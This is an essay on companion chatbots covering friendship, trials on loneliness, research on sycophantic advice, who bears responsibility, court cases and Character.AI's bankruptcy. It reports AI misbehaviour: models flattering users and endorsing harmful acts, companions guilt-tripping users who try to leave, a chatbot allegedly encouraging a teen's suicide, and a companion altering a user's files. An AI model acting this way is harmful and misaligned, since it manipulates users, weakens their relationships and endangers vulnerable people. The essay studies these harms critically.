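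One of Symons and Sanwoolu's reasons is that people have limited time. In the 2013 film *Her*, a lonely writer falls in love with Samantha, an AI operating system, and is shaken to learn that it is talking to thousands of other people at once. Samantha gives up nothing to talk to him, whereas a person who spends Sunday with you gives up whatever else they could have done that day. Symons and Sanwoolu argue that even if engineers limited a companion to a few users, or gave it a supply of "emotional energy" that runs down, it still couldn't weigh one person's claims against another's as a parent or friend must, because AI systems work by optimising a single measure.

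This reply isn't convincing. Natural selection also favoured a single thing, reproductive success, and it produced people who agonise over whether to miss a daughter's school play for a friend's funeral. The point about limited time is better, but easy to exaggerate. A friend's visit means more if they have an exam the next morning, but a retired friend with nothing else to do isn't a worse friend.

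In *With Friends Like These*, Lott and Hasselberger (2025) argue that the problem is on the user's side too. Friends care about each other's good for its own sake. A dog can do well or badly, so its owner can care about its good for its own sake, even if the dog gives less in return. Lott and Hasselberger hold that software has no good of its own, so the user has no such good to care about. If they are right, Mara can be very fond of her companion but can't be its friend.

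Symons and Sanwoolu also suggest that "friend-tools" may make people worse at friendship. In *Ethics at the frontier of human-AI relationships*, Shevlin lists dependency and the loss of social and moral skills among the possible dangers. Someone who spends her evenings with a companion that is never tired, bored or offended gets little practice at dealing with people who are. Researchers can test this worry, unlike the claim about what friendship is. The results may also depend on what the chatbot replaces, since Symons and Sanwoolu accept that people with no prospect of human company will probably be better off with a chatbot.

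### Fifteen minutes at a time

There is fairly good evidence that companion chatbots relieve loneliness for a short while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues measured how lonely people felt, on a 100-point scale, before and after fifteen minutes of various activities, including talking to a chatbot that ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
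| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a chatbot and talking to a person each reduced loneliness by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Loneliness also fell among people who used YouTube, but that drop could have been due to chance. The researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits for failing a check on what the survey had asked them, but the results were similar when they included them.

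The groups were too small to establish that a chatbot is as good as a person, and the person in the comparison was a stranger doing paid work online. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes the relief as temporary and suggests that people may offer something more, such as a way into a wider social circle. Mara's sister, for example, might bring her soup when she is ill or introduce her to someone.

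De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long trial with the more advanced GPT-4. One group of 314 people talked to a companion for fifteen minutes a day, while another group of 362 only rated their loneliness once a day. The companion users' average loneliness rating fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 afterwards, and their ratings after a session were clearly lower than the other group's on four of the seven days. But loneliness also fell over the week among the people who had no chatbot, so the relief seemed temporary, with no sign that it built up. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%, compared with 14%), which could have made the chatbot look more helpful than it was if those who left were the ones it didn't help, although including them made little difference.

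In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues gave GPT-4 three sets of instructions and assigned 1,381 people to the resulting chatbots. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points in fifteen minutes. A formal assistant that would discuss most things but offered no emotional response reduced it by 2.1. A chatbot that would help only with grammar, arithmetic and converting units made no real difference. People rated how "heard" they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion and 25 with the assistant. Feeling heard explained more of the difference in loneliness than how competent people thought the chatbot was.

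### Three to five weeks

A companion chatbot could relieve loneliness every evening and still leave its user with fewer friends by the end of the year. Three trials lasting three to five weeks can't rule this out, but they come closer to testing it than a one-week study would.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in their social lives generally, or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

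That is reassuring, but a trial this small could easily miss a modest effect. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, it had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. In the week-long trial by De Freitas and colleagues, the gap between the chatbot users and the other group was only 0.14 on two of the days.

The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company than the word-game group after one week and after two, at about 1.9 on a five-point scale compared with 1.5. The difference had disappeared by the end of the study. The questionnaire asked whether participants wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now". Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a desire to connect with other people, which would be some reassurance to those who fear that chatbots replace human company. But a participant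 might want company because chatting had put her in a sociable mood or because it had left her unsatisfied.

Guingrich and Graziano found larger differences within the Replika group. People who wanted company more at the start tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40), and those who saw it as more humanlike tended to say it had affected their relationships more (0.52). They mostly thought the effect was good. But their scores on a separate questionnaire about their social lives were no different from other people's, so they may have been wrong about the effect. Loneliness at the start didn't predict how humanlike people found Replika. The 31 more vulnerable users, who had more mental health problems and lower self-esteem, didn't report larger effects than the other 47.

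There was also little sign of addiction. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using it, compared with 62% of the word-game players. But the researchers had recruited people to use Replika, and people who seek out a companion themselves may well find it harder to give up.

Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week trial in which Chandra and colleagues encouraged 89 people to talk to general-purpose chatbots about their feelings, while 60 others carried on as usual. The first group grew more attached to the chatbots but not more dependent on them, and they increasingly said they liked spending time with other people.

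*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a much bigger trial at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

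By the end of the trial, participants were on average very slightly less lonely and spent very slightly less time with people. Everyone used ChatGPT, so either change could have had another cause, such as the time of year. Those who used it for longer each day ended up lonelier (regression coefficient 0.03), less sociable (−0.05), more emotionally dependent on the chatbot (0.10) and more prone to compulsive use (0.04). These associations are small, and they don't show that longer use caused the differences, because participants chose how long to talk. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that wouldn't account for someone whose boyfriend left her in the second week and who then had more time and more to talk about.

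The randomised parts of Fang and colleagues' trial complicate the idea that warmth makes people dependent. After adjustment for time spent, people who used the expressive voice were less dependent than people who only typed (−0.11), and slightly less lonely. Personal conversations left people a little lonelier than conversations on topics of their choice, but less dependent. The advantages of voice shrank among people who used it for longer, and those who spent a long time with the neutral voice saw less of other people.

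### People who already have a companion

In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) surveyed 101 users each of ChatGPT and Replika, found through social media groups and a recruitment site, and interviewed 30 of them. Participants had to have used the chatbot for more than three hours a week, or about 26 minutes a day, for at least a month. The heaviest user in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged under 28 minutes a day and so would only just have qualified.

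The Replika users mostly treated the chatbot as a friend, and many treated it as a partner. They reported far more love for it than the ChatGPT users did for ChatGPT, by 1.3 standard deviations. They were also somewhat more depressed, by 0.37 standard deviations. They seemed lonelier too, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

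We can't tell from Manoli and colleagues' survey whether Replika makes people depressed or depressed people choose Replika. The survey also had no comparison group of people without chatbots. People whose companions had made them miserable might have deleted them before the survey, while people very attached to theirs would be especially likely to belong to a group for users.

The two groups gave their chatbots similar scores for moral agency, such as having a sense of right and wrong, even though Replika users thought theirs was much more sentient. Like Semler, many of these users seem to treat knowing right from wrong as separate from being able to feel. Their views are not evidence that they are right about the chatbots.

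*Chatbot Companionship* (2024) studied people who already used companions and found no direct link between how long their sessions were and how lonely they were. Whether their use had become compulsive did seem to matter. Problems with compulsive use were worst in two of the types of user it identified, lonely moderate users and "fulfilled dependent users". The second type makes it hard to judge companions by how satisfied their users are, because these people are content but have trouble controlling their use.

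In all of these studies, people described their own relationships. Someone who has drifted away from her sister may not notice, or may think the break was overdue, and her sister might give a different account.

### Taking the user's side

A chatbot can also affect a relationship through the advice it gives. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies what it calls social sycophancy, which is affirming a user's actions or self-image and not just her stated opinions. A chatbot can flatter a user this way while disagreeing with her, for example by answering "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you."

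They tested eleven language models on three kinds of material. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) date these tests to between March and August 2025 and name the models, which included GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. For two of the three sets, another model sorted the replies, and the researchers calculated

endorsement rate = affirming replies / (affirming replies + disapproving replies)

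On 3,027 requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the person's actions or plans 39% of the time. The models' average was 48% higher (the paper's chart suggests that this means percentage points). On 6,560 statements about harmful or irresponsible acts, such as faking a former supervisor's signature, the models' average rate was 47%. That rate counts only replies that explicitly took a side, about 1,430 for a typical model, so a typical model openly endorsed roughly a tenth of all the acts. Many of the uncounted replies may have helped the person without comment, and Cheng and colleagues found the same general pattern when they counted replies in other ways.

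The third set came from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and told the models to answer only whether the writer was at fault. On average the models cleared the writer 51% of the time. Random guessing would give about the same rate, so this result alone doesn't distinguish flattery from bad judgment. To tell them apart, we would also need to know how often the same models blamed writers the forum had cleared. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models rarely blame the narrator unless someone asks for a verdict, which makes flattery the more likely explanation.

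Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to find out how such advice affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed it to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour.

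| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right, out of 7 | Willingness to repair, out of 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The figures show how people who got supportive advice differed from those who got critical advice. The last row is the closest to ordinary life and has the smallest effects. A half-point drop in willingness to repair the relationship is about 10%, which is still a lot for one short conversation. Cheng and colleagues also analysed messages participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of those who received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received supportive advice.

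A friendlier tone made no difference to these results. People trusted advice less if they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much, so a notice that says "You are chatting with an AI" would be a poor remedy here too. Personality, age and other traits also made little difference, so this isn't only a problem for vulnerable people. The advice did have a stronger effect on people who thought its source was objective, at least in the experiment that measured this.

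An important limitation is that everyone received either support or criticism, so we can't tell how much the supportive chatbot discouraged apologies and how much the critical one encouraged them. Cheng and colleagues had a fair reason for leaving out "neutral" replies, which people tended to read as support, but the limitation remains. An apology also isn't always the right outcome. The real conflicts in the third experiment were ambiguous, and GPT-4o was instructed to find fault whatever the person told it, so some of the people it persuaded to apologise may not have owed anyone an apology.

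The study also has more familiar limits. The researchers measured what people intended just after the conversation, not whether they ever called the other person. Companies have released several generations of models since the tests, and newer ones may flatter less. But companies still have an incentive to build chatbots that flatter, because participants thought the sycophantic replies were better, trusted the chatbot more, and were about 13% more willing to use it again. The goodbye experiments found that users are annoyed when a chatbot begs them not to leave, but hardly anyone complains about being told they were right.

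The supportive replies were also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. This is probably part of why they made people less willing to apologise. It is also unfair to the other person, who isn't there to answer.

### From effects to conduct

Even if longer trials proved that companion chatbots damage friendships, that wouldn't show that a chatbot is any kind of agent. Alcohol has ruined many marriages, but we don't think it mistreats people. Symons and Abumusab argue that the social effects of AI systems will depend partly on how much agency the systems have and what kind. Even if that is true, we can't infer agency from a large effect, because television had large effects too.

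The experiments show that a chatbot's effects depend on how it behaves, so measuring hours of use isn't enough. De Freitas and colleagues gave people the same model for the same fifteen minutes, and it relieved loneliness about four times as much when it talked like a companion as when it talked like a formal assistant. Cheng and colleagues changed only which side GPT-4o took, and this changed how willing people were to make peace.

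These experiments don't prove that chatbots are agents. Tablets of the same size also have different effects if they contain different drugs, and nobody calls a tablet an agent. But we can describe what is wrong with a tablet without mentioning anyone's point of view, which we can't do for advice that ignores the other side of a quarrel. To see the fault in that advice, we have to read it as part of a dispute between two people and compare it with what a fair adviser would have said. A one-sided pamphlet can have the same fault, but a pamphlet has an author to complain to, and it doesn't adapt to what each reader says about her sister.

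Suppose that after six months with a companion chatbot, Mara sees her sister half as often as before. The app may simply take up her evenings. It may have agreed with her about every quarrel, so that she no longer thinks she has anything to apologise for. Or she may stay in because its remark about loneliness made her feel guilty about going out. A daily time limit would help with the first problem but might do nothing about the others, since such a remark takes only a few seconds to read. To find the cause, someone would have to read the conversations to see what the chatbot said before she cancelled plans with her sister. They could also give the same model a similar story in which the sister was plainly in the right, and see whether it still agreed with Mara.

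A chatbot's effect on a relationship isn't a reliable measure of how well it behaved. The message about loneliness would have been a bad one to send even if Mara had gone to dinner, and good advice can also keep people apart. Suppose her sister had been borrowing money from her for years and insulting her when she asked for it back. Mara asks the companion what it thinks. It asks how her sister would describe things, points out what Mara could have done better, and says she is entitled to keep her distance. She stops going to the dinners. A survey would also record that as less time with family, but a good friend might have given her the same advice.

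## Who answers when a chatbot treats someone badly

If Mara complains that the chatbot guilt-tripped her into staying at home, the company may gladly agree and apologise that its AI behaved unexpectedly. The fault will then seem to lie with a program, which nobody can sue or embarrass. Timaite and Castelle call this "agency washing", and Véliz fears that it will make designers careless.

Calling the chatbot a tool creates a different problem. When somebody gets hurt with a hammer, we look at who was holding it and sometimes at who made it. An investigator who treated the chatbot the same way would read Mara's messages and the company's instructions, and might find nothing wrong with either. She had mentioned a dinner, and the company had told the model to be warm and take an interest in her life. The trouble was in the model's replies, so an investigator who never examined them could easily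 conclude that the product worked and Mara was oversensitive.

### Machines that nobody controls

The company might also reply, sincerely, that nobody there could have prevented the message. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that such replies would become more common and would sometimes be right.

Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. To have control in this sense, they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely what to do. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the user along with the operating manual. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are responsible, because everyone knows how candles work, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles don't explode in normal use.

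A machine that keeps learning changes its own behaviour after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to traffic patterns and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually perform well on average, but couldn't have predicted this incident. The lift learns by trial and error, so some mistakes are unavoidable, however skilled its engineers are. Matthias also describes a robot dog that learns to gallop to save its battery and runs into a child. He concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be justly responsible for what they do. Society must either give them up or live with a gap that our usual ideas of responsibility can't close.

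Nobody wrote or foresaw the reply to Mara, so her case seems to fit. But Matthias sets aside two points that matter for chatbots. He grants in one footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a risky lift without a proper warning. In another, he accepts that manufacturers can predict a machine's behaviour statistically, but he thinks this doesn't help because it can't rule out errors. Statistics can still help a lot in deciding whom to blame. A brewer who knows that one bottle in a thousand will burst shouldn't sell them, even if he can't tell which one it will be. De Freitas and colleagues used only 200 goodbyes to test each app for manipulative replies, and a company could cheaply run the same test on its own product. Voinea and colleagues hold companies to a similar standard.

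Companies also have more control over their chatbots than the manufacturers Matthias described have over their machines. He worried about machines that keep learning while they operate out of their makers' sight. A company can usually monitor its chatbot's conversations, and the underlying model typically stays the same between updates, even as the app's record of Mara grows. Matthias also thought we can't do without learning machines, because simpler ones can't explore planets or diagnose cancer in places without a specialist. It is hard to make that case for a companion chatbot that pleads with users when they try to leave.

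That leaves the occasional reply that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Matthias mentions ordinary accidents of this kind. If a technician on Earth steers a rover on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is to blame and society bears the cost. Taxes and insurance exist partly for such cases. The law can also make someone pay without finding fault, as it often does with people who keep dangerous animals. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is, because someone can owe compensation for a harm that is nobody's fault.

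Nearly two decades later, Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. His remark fits better with the view that companies are avoiding responsibility they could bear than with the view that they have too little control to bear it.

### Blaming whoever is nearest

People can also be too quick to find someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the blame for a failure may fall on a person who had little control over it. That person protects the technology by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by taking the force of a crash.

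One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. Thinking there was too much water, the operators shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made a serious mistake, but the control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water, and the plant's managers had ignored trouble with clogged filters for weeks. Elish also discusses the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Prosecutors later charged her but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

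No person operates a companion chatbot during a conversation, so the nearest human is usually the user. People will tell Mara that she should have known it was only an app. When a chatbot harms a teenager, they ask what his parents were doing. Some users and parents may deserve some blame, as Mara does for leaving her sister in the restaurant. But she controlled only whether she went out, not how the model would use what she had told it about her family.

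Elish applies the term "moral crumple zone" to people who take the blame when an automated system fails, but a chatbot could also take the blame, with less trouble for the company. The public can direct any amount of anger at the chatbot, and the company can withdraw it and release the same model under another name.

### Can it be right to resent a chatbot?

If Mara is angry with the chatbot itself, is she making a mistake? In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson used the term "reactive attitudes" for feelings such as resentment and gratitude, which respond to the attitude that someone shows towards us. A man who treads on your hand by accident may hurt you as much as one who does it out of contempt, but you will resent only the second man.

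Strawson thought we give up resentment for two kinds of reason. We may learn something about the act, for example that the man didn't see your hand, in which case you could still resent him on another occasion. Or we may learn something about the person, for example that he is a small child, and then we stop treating him as someone who owes us regard in the ordinary way. "It was a fluke" would be the first kind of excuse for Mara's chatbot. "It's only a program" is the second kind, and it would excuse everything the chatbot ever did.

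Anger at machines is common, and one explanation is that people are really angry with the designers. *Rage Against the Machine* (Blog of the APA, 2023) expresses doubt about this explanation, and stronger doubt that anger at the machines themselves is irrational. A man shouting at a printer isn't usually thinking about an engineer, but he isn't waiting for the printer to explain itself either. Resentment involves more than frustration because it includes the thought that somebody owed you better.

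In *Robots and reactive attitudes*, Antill (2024) argues that a sufficiently sophisticated AI could be an appropriate object of reactive attitudes such as love, and therefore of moral concern, even if it had no consciousness. This mainly concerns what we could owe the machine, and it takes a further argument to show that the machine could owe us something. Parents love a newborn baby, but they would be wrong to resent it for crying at night. So even if Antill is right about love, Mara's resentment may not be appropriate. Still, Antill's argument, like Semler's case for moral agency without consciousness, means that nobody can dismiss her resentment merely by pointing out that the chatbot feels nothing.

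Ho's *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots* draws the opposite lesson from Strawson, using his account of the participant attitude to argue that humans and robots would differ morally even if robots behaved at least as well as we do.

The most practical objection to resenting a chatbot is that the chatbot can't do what resentment calls for. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) reproduces a 1979 IBM slide with the warning that computers must never make management decisions because nobody can hold a computer accountable. In Mara's case, accountability could mean answering for the message, suffering some penalty for it, or making amends.

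A chatbot can give reasons for how it treated someone, but they may not be the real explanation, since chatbots' reasons tend to shift along with their verdicts. It is harder to imagine how a chatbot could be punished. Himma would rule out punishing anything that can't feel shame. This may be too strict, because we punish companies, which have no feelings of their own. But a company has money to lose and employees who care about losing it, while a chatbot has no money and, as far as anyone can tell, wouldn't mind being deleted.

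Amends are the most promising of the three. The chatbot could help Mara write to her sister, encourage her to arrange another dinner, and never mention its loneliness again. That would be worthwhile, but it wouldn't be much of an apology, because the chatbot would sacrifice nothing. If a bank automatically sent flowers to every customer who complained, few would feel that anyone was sorry.

So Mara's anger makes sense as a reaction to what the message did, but the chatbot can't give her what people who resent someone normally want. People at the company can explain what happened, face consequences and change the product.

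### Whom people blame in practice

In a 2020 paper, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about accidents in cars that a human and a machine drove together. When only one of the two had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, people blamed the machine less, as Elish would lead us to expect.

Minjoo Joo's 2024 research is more relevant to the worry about agency washing. People who thought an AI had a more humanlike mind blamed it more for wrongdoing. When Joo asked them to divide the blame among those involved, they also gave the company a smaller share. But when they rated each party separately, they blamed the company no less. So blaming a manipulative chatbot need not mean blaming its maker less, as long as people can blame each party as much as they think it deserves.

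Gabriel Lima and colleagues found in 2021 that people wanted to punish automated agents for causing harm, even though they attributed no mental states to the agents and didn't think punishment would deter anyone or satisfy the demand for retribution. People were also unwilling to let these agents own assets, without which the agents couldn't pay a fine.

Participants in these experiments mostly judged incidents that had happened to someone else. For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions and lived with them for three months to two years. Six had never programmed before, and nine considered the companion a romantic partner. These were "agentic" companions, which keep long-term memories, run on a timer, send the first message and use other software.

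The women knew how their companions worked, yet they often thought of them as making their own choices. One had mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school. Later, after a timer woke the companion, it looked up the school's website. She knew the wake-up was automatic because she had set it up, but she saw the search as "something he decided at that moment" and was very moved.

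Feng and colleagues point out that this way of thinking can blur responsibility. The developer, the user and the model all contribute to what a companion does, but the user may see the result as the companion's decision alone. She may also prefer this view, because a companion that makes no choices would seem less like a partner. If so, companies would have little need to shift responsibility onto the chatbot themselves.

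When something went wrong, though, the women mostly dealt with it practically. One woman's companion altered files on her computer and disrupted its own messaging connection, so she removed its permission to edit anything. Another woman stopped trying to correct a companion that kept choosing the wrong software tools, and spent more time with a different model. A third told her companion that she felt hurt when it failed to remember or understand her, then discussed with it how to change the design to prevent this. In Strawson's terms, she first treated it as someone who had hurt her, then as something to repair, apparently without feeling any contradiction.

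We can't tell from ten women from one social media platform how common any of this is. They also had powers that Mara lacks. She can tell her companion that it upset her, or delete it, but she can't rewrite its instructions or look at its code.

Feng and colleagues also inspected the code and instructions of twelve open-source projects, without running them. Unwanted messages from three of the projects would look much the same to the user but have different explanations, so it is worth examining what a system does before deciding who is at fault.

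| System | What should prevent an unwanted message | What it means if one arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miru, a companion | The app's code checks whether the user has recently been active | The developer's checks missed a situation |
| GAIA, an assistant | The instructions tell the model to stop quietly if something woke it by mistake | The model ignored its instructions |
| dylan-heartbeat, a companion | The model has to produce a special marker, or the app sends whatever it wrote | The system may be working as designed |

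When a user turns down an invitation, one companion waits longer before inviting her again, while another records her response in its notes on the relationship. She can't tell from the conversation which will happen. Feng and colleagues want developers to give users limits that the code enforces, and to make clear which limits are only instructions. Both changes would help users and anyone trying to work out afterwards who made the decision that mattered.

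### Courts and statutes

Courts have made considerable progress on who is responsible for what chatbots do without deciding whether chatbots are agents. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. According to another page on the site, the airline didn't give the reduction after the trip. When Moffatt asked for the money, Air Canada refused and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said.

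In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia said the airline was in effect arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay Moffatt, the customer, about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. It had to decide whether the chatbot's answer was misleading and whether a customer could reasonably rely on it, but not whether the chatbot had intended anything.

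*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a far graver harm, the death of a 14-year-old boy. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind Character.AI, along with Google, in 2024. She alleged that her son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself shortly after encouragement from a chatbot imitating a *Game of Thrones* character, according to Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother's lawsuit over son's suicide* (2026). Character Technologies argued that free-speech law protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech, and let most of the case proceed. The judge allowed product-defect claims about the app's design, but not about the ideas its characters expressed.

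That distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a lawnmower. The sentence about Mara's sister expresses an idea, but a tendency to produce such sentences whenever a user tries to leave is a feature of the product. A court could therefore treat the tendency as a defect without ruling on each sentence, though it would need evidence of how the chatbot behaves across many conversations.

The courts never decided the point in Garcia's case. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the suit, giving the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that the companies had agreed in principle to settle several similar suits. Settlements can spare families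 a trial, but they leave no finding about what the chatbot did wrong or who should have prevented it.

California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars a defence that Mara's company might be tempted to use. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The law addresses much of Véliz's worry without denying that AI systems act autonomously or requiring anyone to call the chatbot a tool.

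Another California law, SB 243, applies to companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Extra rules protect children, and people injured by a violation can sue. Feng and colleagues object that such laws concentrate on disclosure, when the women they interviewed already knew they were talking to an AI. A company could also send Mara the message while complying fully with the law.

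Some states have also ruled out legal personhood for AI, as Idaho did in 2022 and Utah in 2024. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would do the same and declare AI systems nonsentient. These measures don't settle whether a chatbot is an agent in the philosophical sense, because legal personhood is a different status. Dogs plainly act without being legal persons, and even companies, which aren't conscious, have that status. The best argument for such laws is that a chatbot with legal personhood could become a defendant with no money. But lawmakers can prevent that without declaring machines nonsentient, and a legislature is poorly placed to know whether the declaration will always be true.

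The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would make developers liable for unintended things their models do to third parties. Mara's sister might count as a third party, but the drafters presumably had more serious harms in mind than a spoiled dinner.

### When the company can't pay

All of these rules assume there will be a company to hold responsible. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" for its financial problems, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that also mentions high costs and possible liabilities from litigation. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt.

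In early December the company announced the winning bids in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A buyer called Smirks and Pangs offered over $32 million in cash and other consideration for the app, the brand and the AI models. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims that the company holds. The court had not yet approved either sale and was due to hold a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

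Even if the bids exceed the debt, some creditors may not get all their money. Only part of the larger bid is cash. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash at $24.7 million and reports that the company still faces private lawsuits and investigations by American states. Bankruptcy also has costs, and some creditors get paid before others. If $10 million were left for people with $40 million in claims of equal rank, each would receive 25 cents on the dollar, however good their case was.

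The company is also trying to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows, according to its court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Generally, the buyer in such a sale doesn't take on the seller's old liabilities, and people with claims must seek payment from the sale proceeds. The app is supposed to keep running without interruption, and adult users will keep their characters and chat histories, but the company will not transfer accounts belonging to users under 18. A character that treated an adult user badly before the sale could therefore still be available to her afterward, under an owner with no duty to compensate her.

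Looking only at the company would be a serious mistake in a bankruptcy sale, because responsibility for past harm may stay with what is left of the old business while whatever caused the harm goes to the new one. Someone has to examine how the chatbots behave and make sure that the buyer fixes them. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that two days after the filing, state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues".

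Holding companies responsible works better if someone else can pay damages when they can't. Google, which can easily afford to pay, was also a defendant in Garcia's case. Legislatures could require companion companies to carry insurance, as most places require of drivers, so that compensation wouldn't depend on whether the business survived. Insurers would then have a reason to test the chatbots. Insurance can't explain what happened or apologize, but the people who designed the product could still do both, even if the company had no money left.

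### What the company owes Mara

Mara sends the company a copy of the conversation. Somebody there first has to read the reply and recognise that it was a bad way to treat her, whether or not they would call the chatbot an agent. If they checked only that the app worked and that no employee had written the reply, they would close the case.

They then need to know what caused the reply. They could rerun the conversation from the point at which Mara says she is leaving. Suppose they do this 200 times and the chatbot uses guilt in 60 of the replies, too many to be a fluke. If the same model does so only four times without the company's instructions for the persona, the instructions are probably the main cause, and whoever wrote and approved them should explain why. If the rate hardly changes, the cause is probably the model or its training, which a separate company may have supplied. In either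 case, they find out which people should answer by studying what the chatbot does.

Suppose instead that the chatbot sends such a message only once in every thousand goodbyes. A test with 200 goodbyes would then have about an 18% chance of catching it:

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 0.18

A careful company could easily miss it, and perhaps nobody would be to blame the first time it happened. But if users say goodbye a million times a day, they will get about a thousand such messages daily. The message looks like a fluke to Mara, but complaints will soon show the company that it happens at a steady rate. After a month, the company can no longer claim that it couldn't have known. The gap that Matthias described may be real on the first day, but it closes as the company learns of the problem.

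Judging the chatbot's conduct supports holding the company responsible, because it provides much of the evidence. The two conflict only if people treat blame as a fixed amount to be divided, or if the company successfully uses the chatbot's behaviour as an excuse. AB 316 rules out that excuse in California's courts, but companies can still make it in public statements.

The answer would be different if Mara had built the companion herself, like the women Feng and colleagues interviewed. She would have written its instructions, so if she had told it to be possessive, she would have little reason to complain that it was. But if she had started from a free project whose default settings made the companion treat every absence as coldness, the project's developer would bear some responsibility too, particularly if most of its users couldn't program.

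On these facts, Mara probably couldn't win much in court. She lost an evening, knew she was talking to an AI, and chose to stay at home. The company still owes her an apology, an honest account of why its product sent the message, and a change that prevents similar messages. If another chatbot delivers the apology, she would be right to ask for one from a person.
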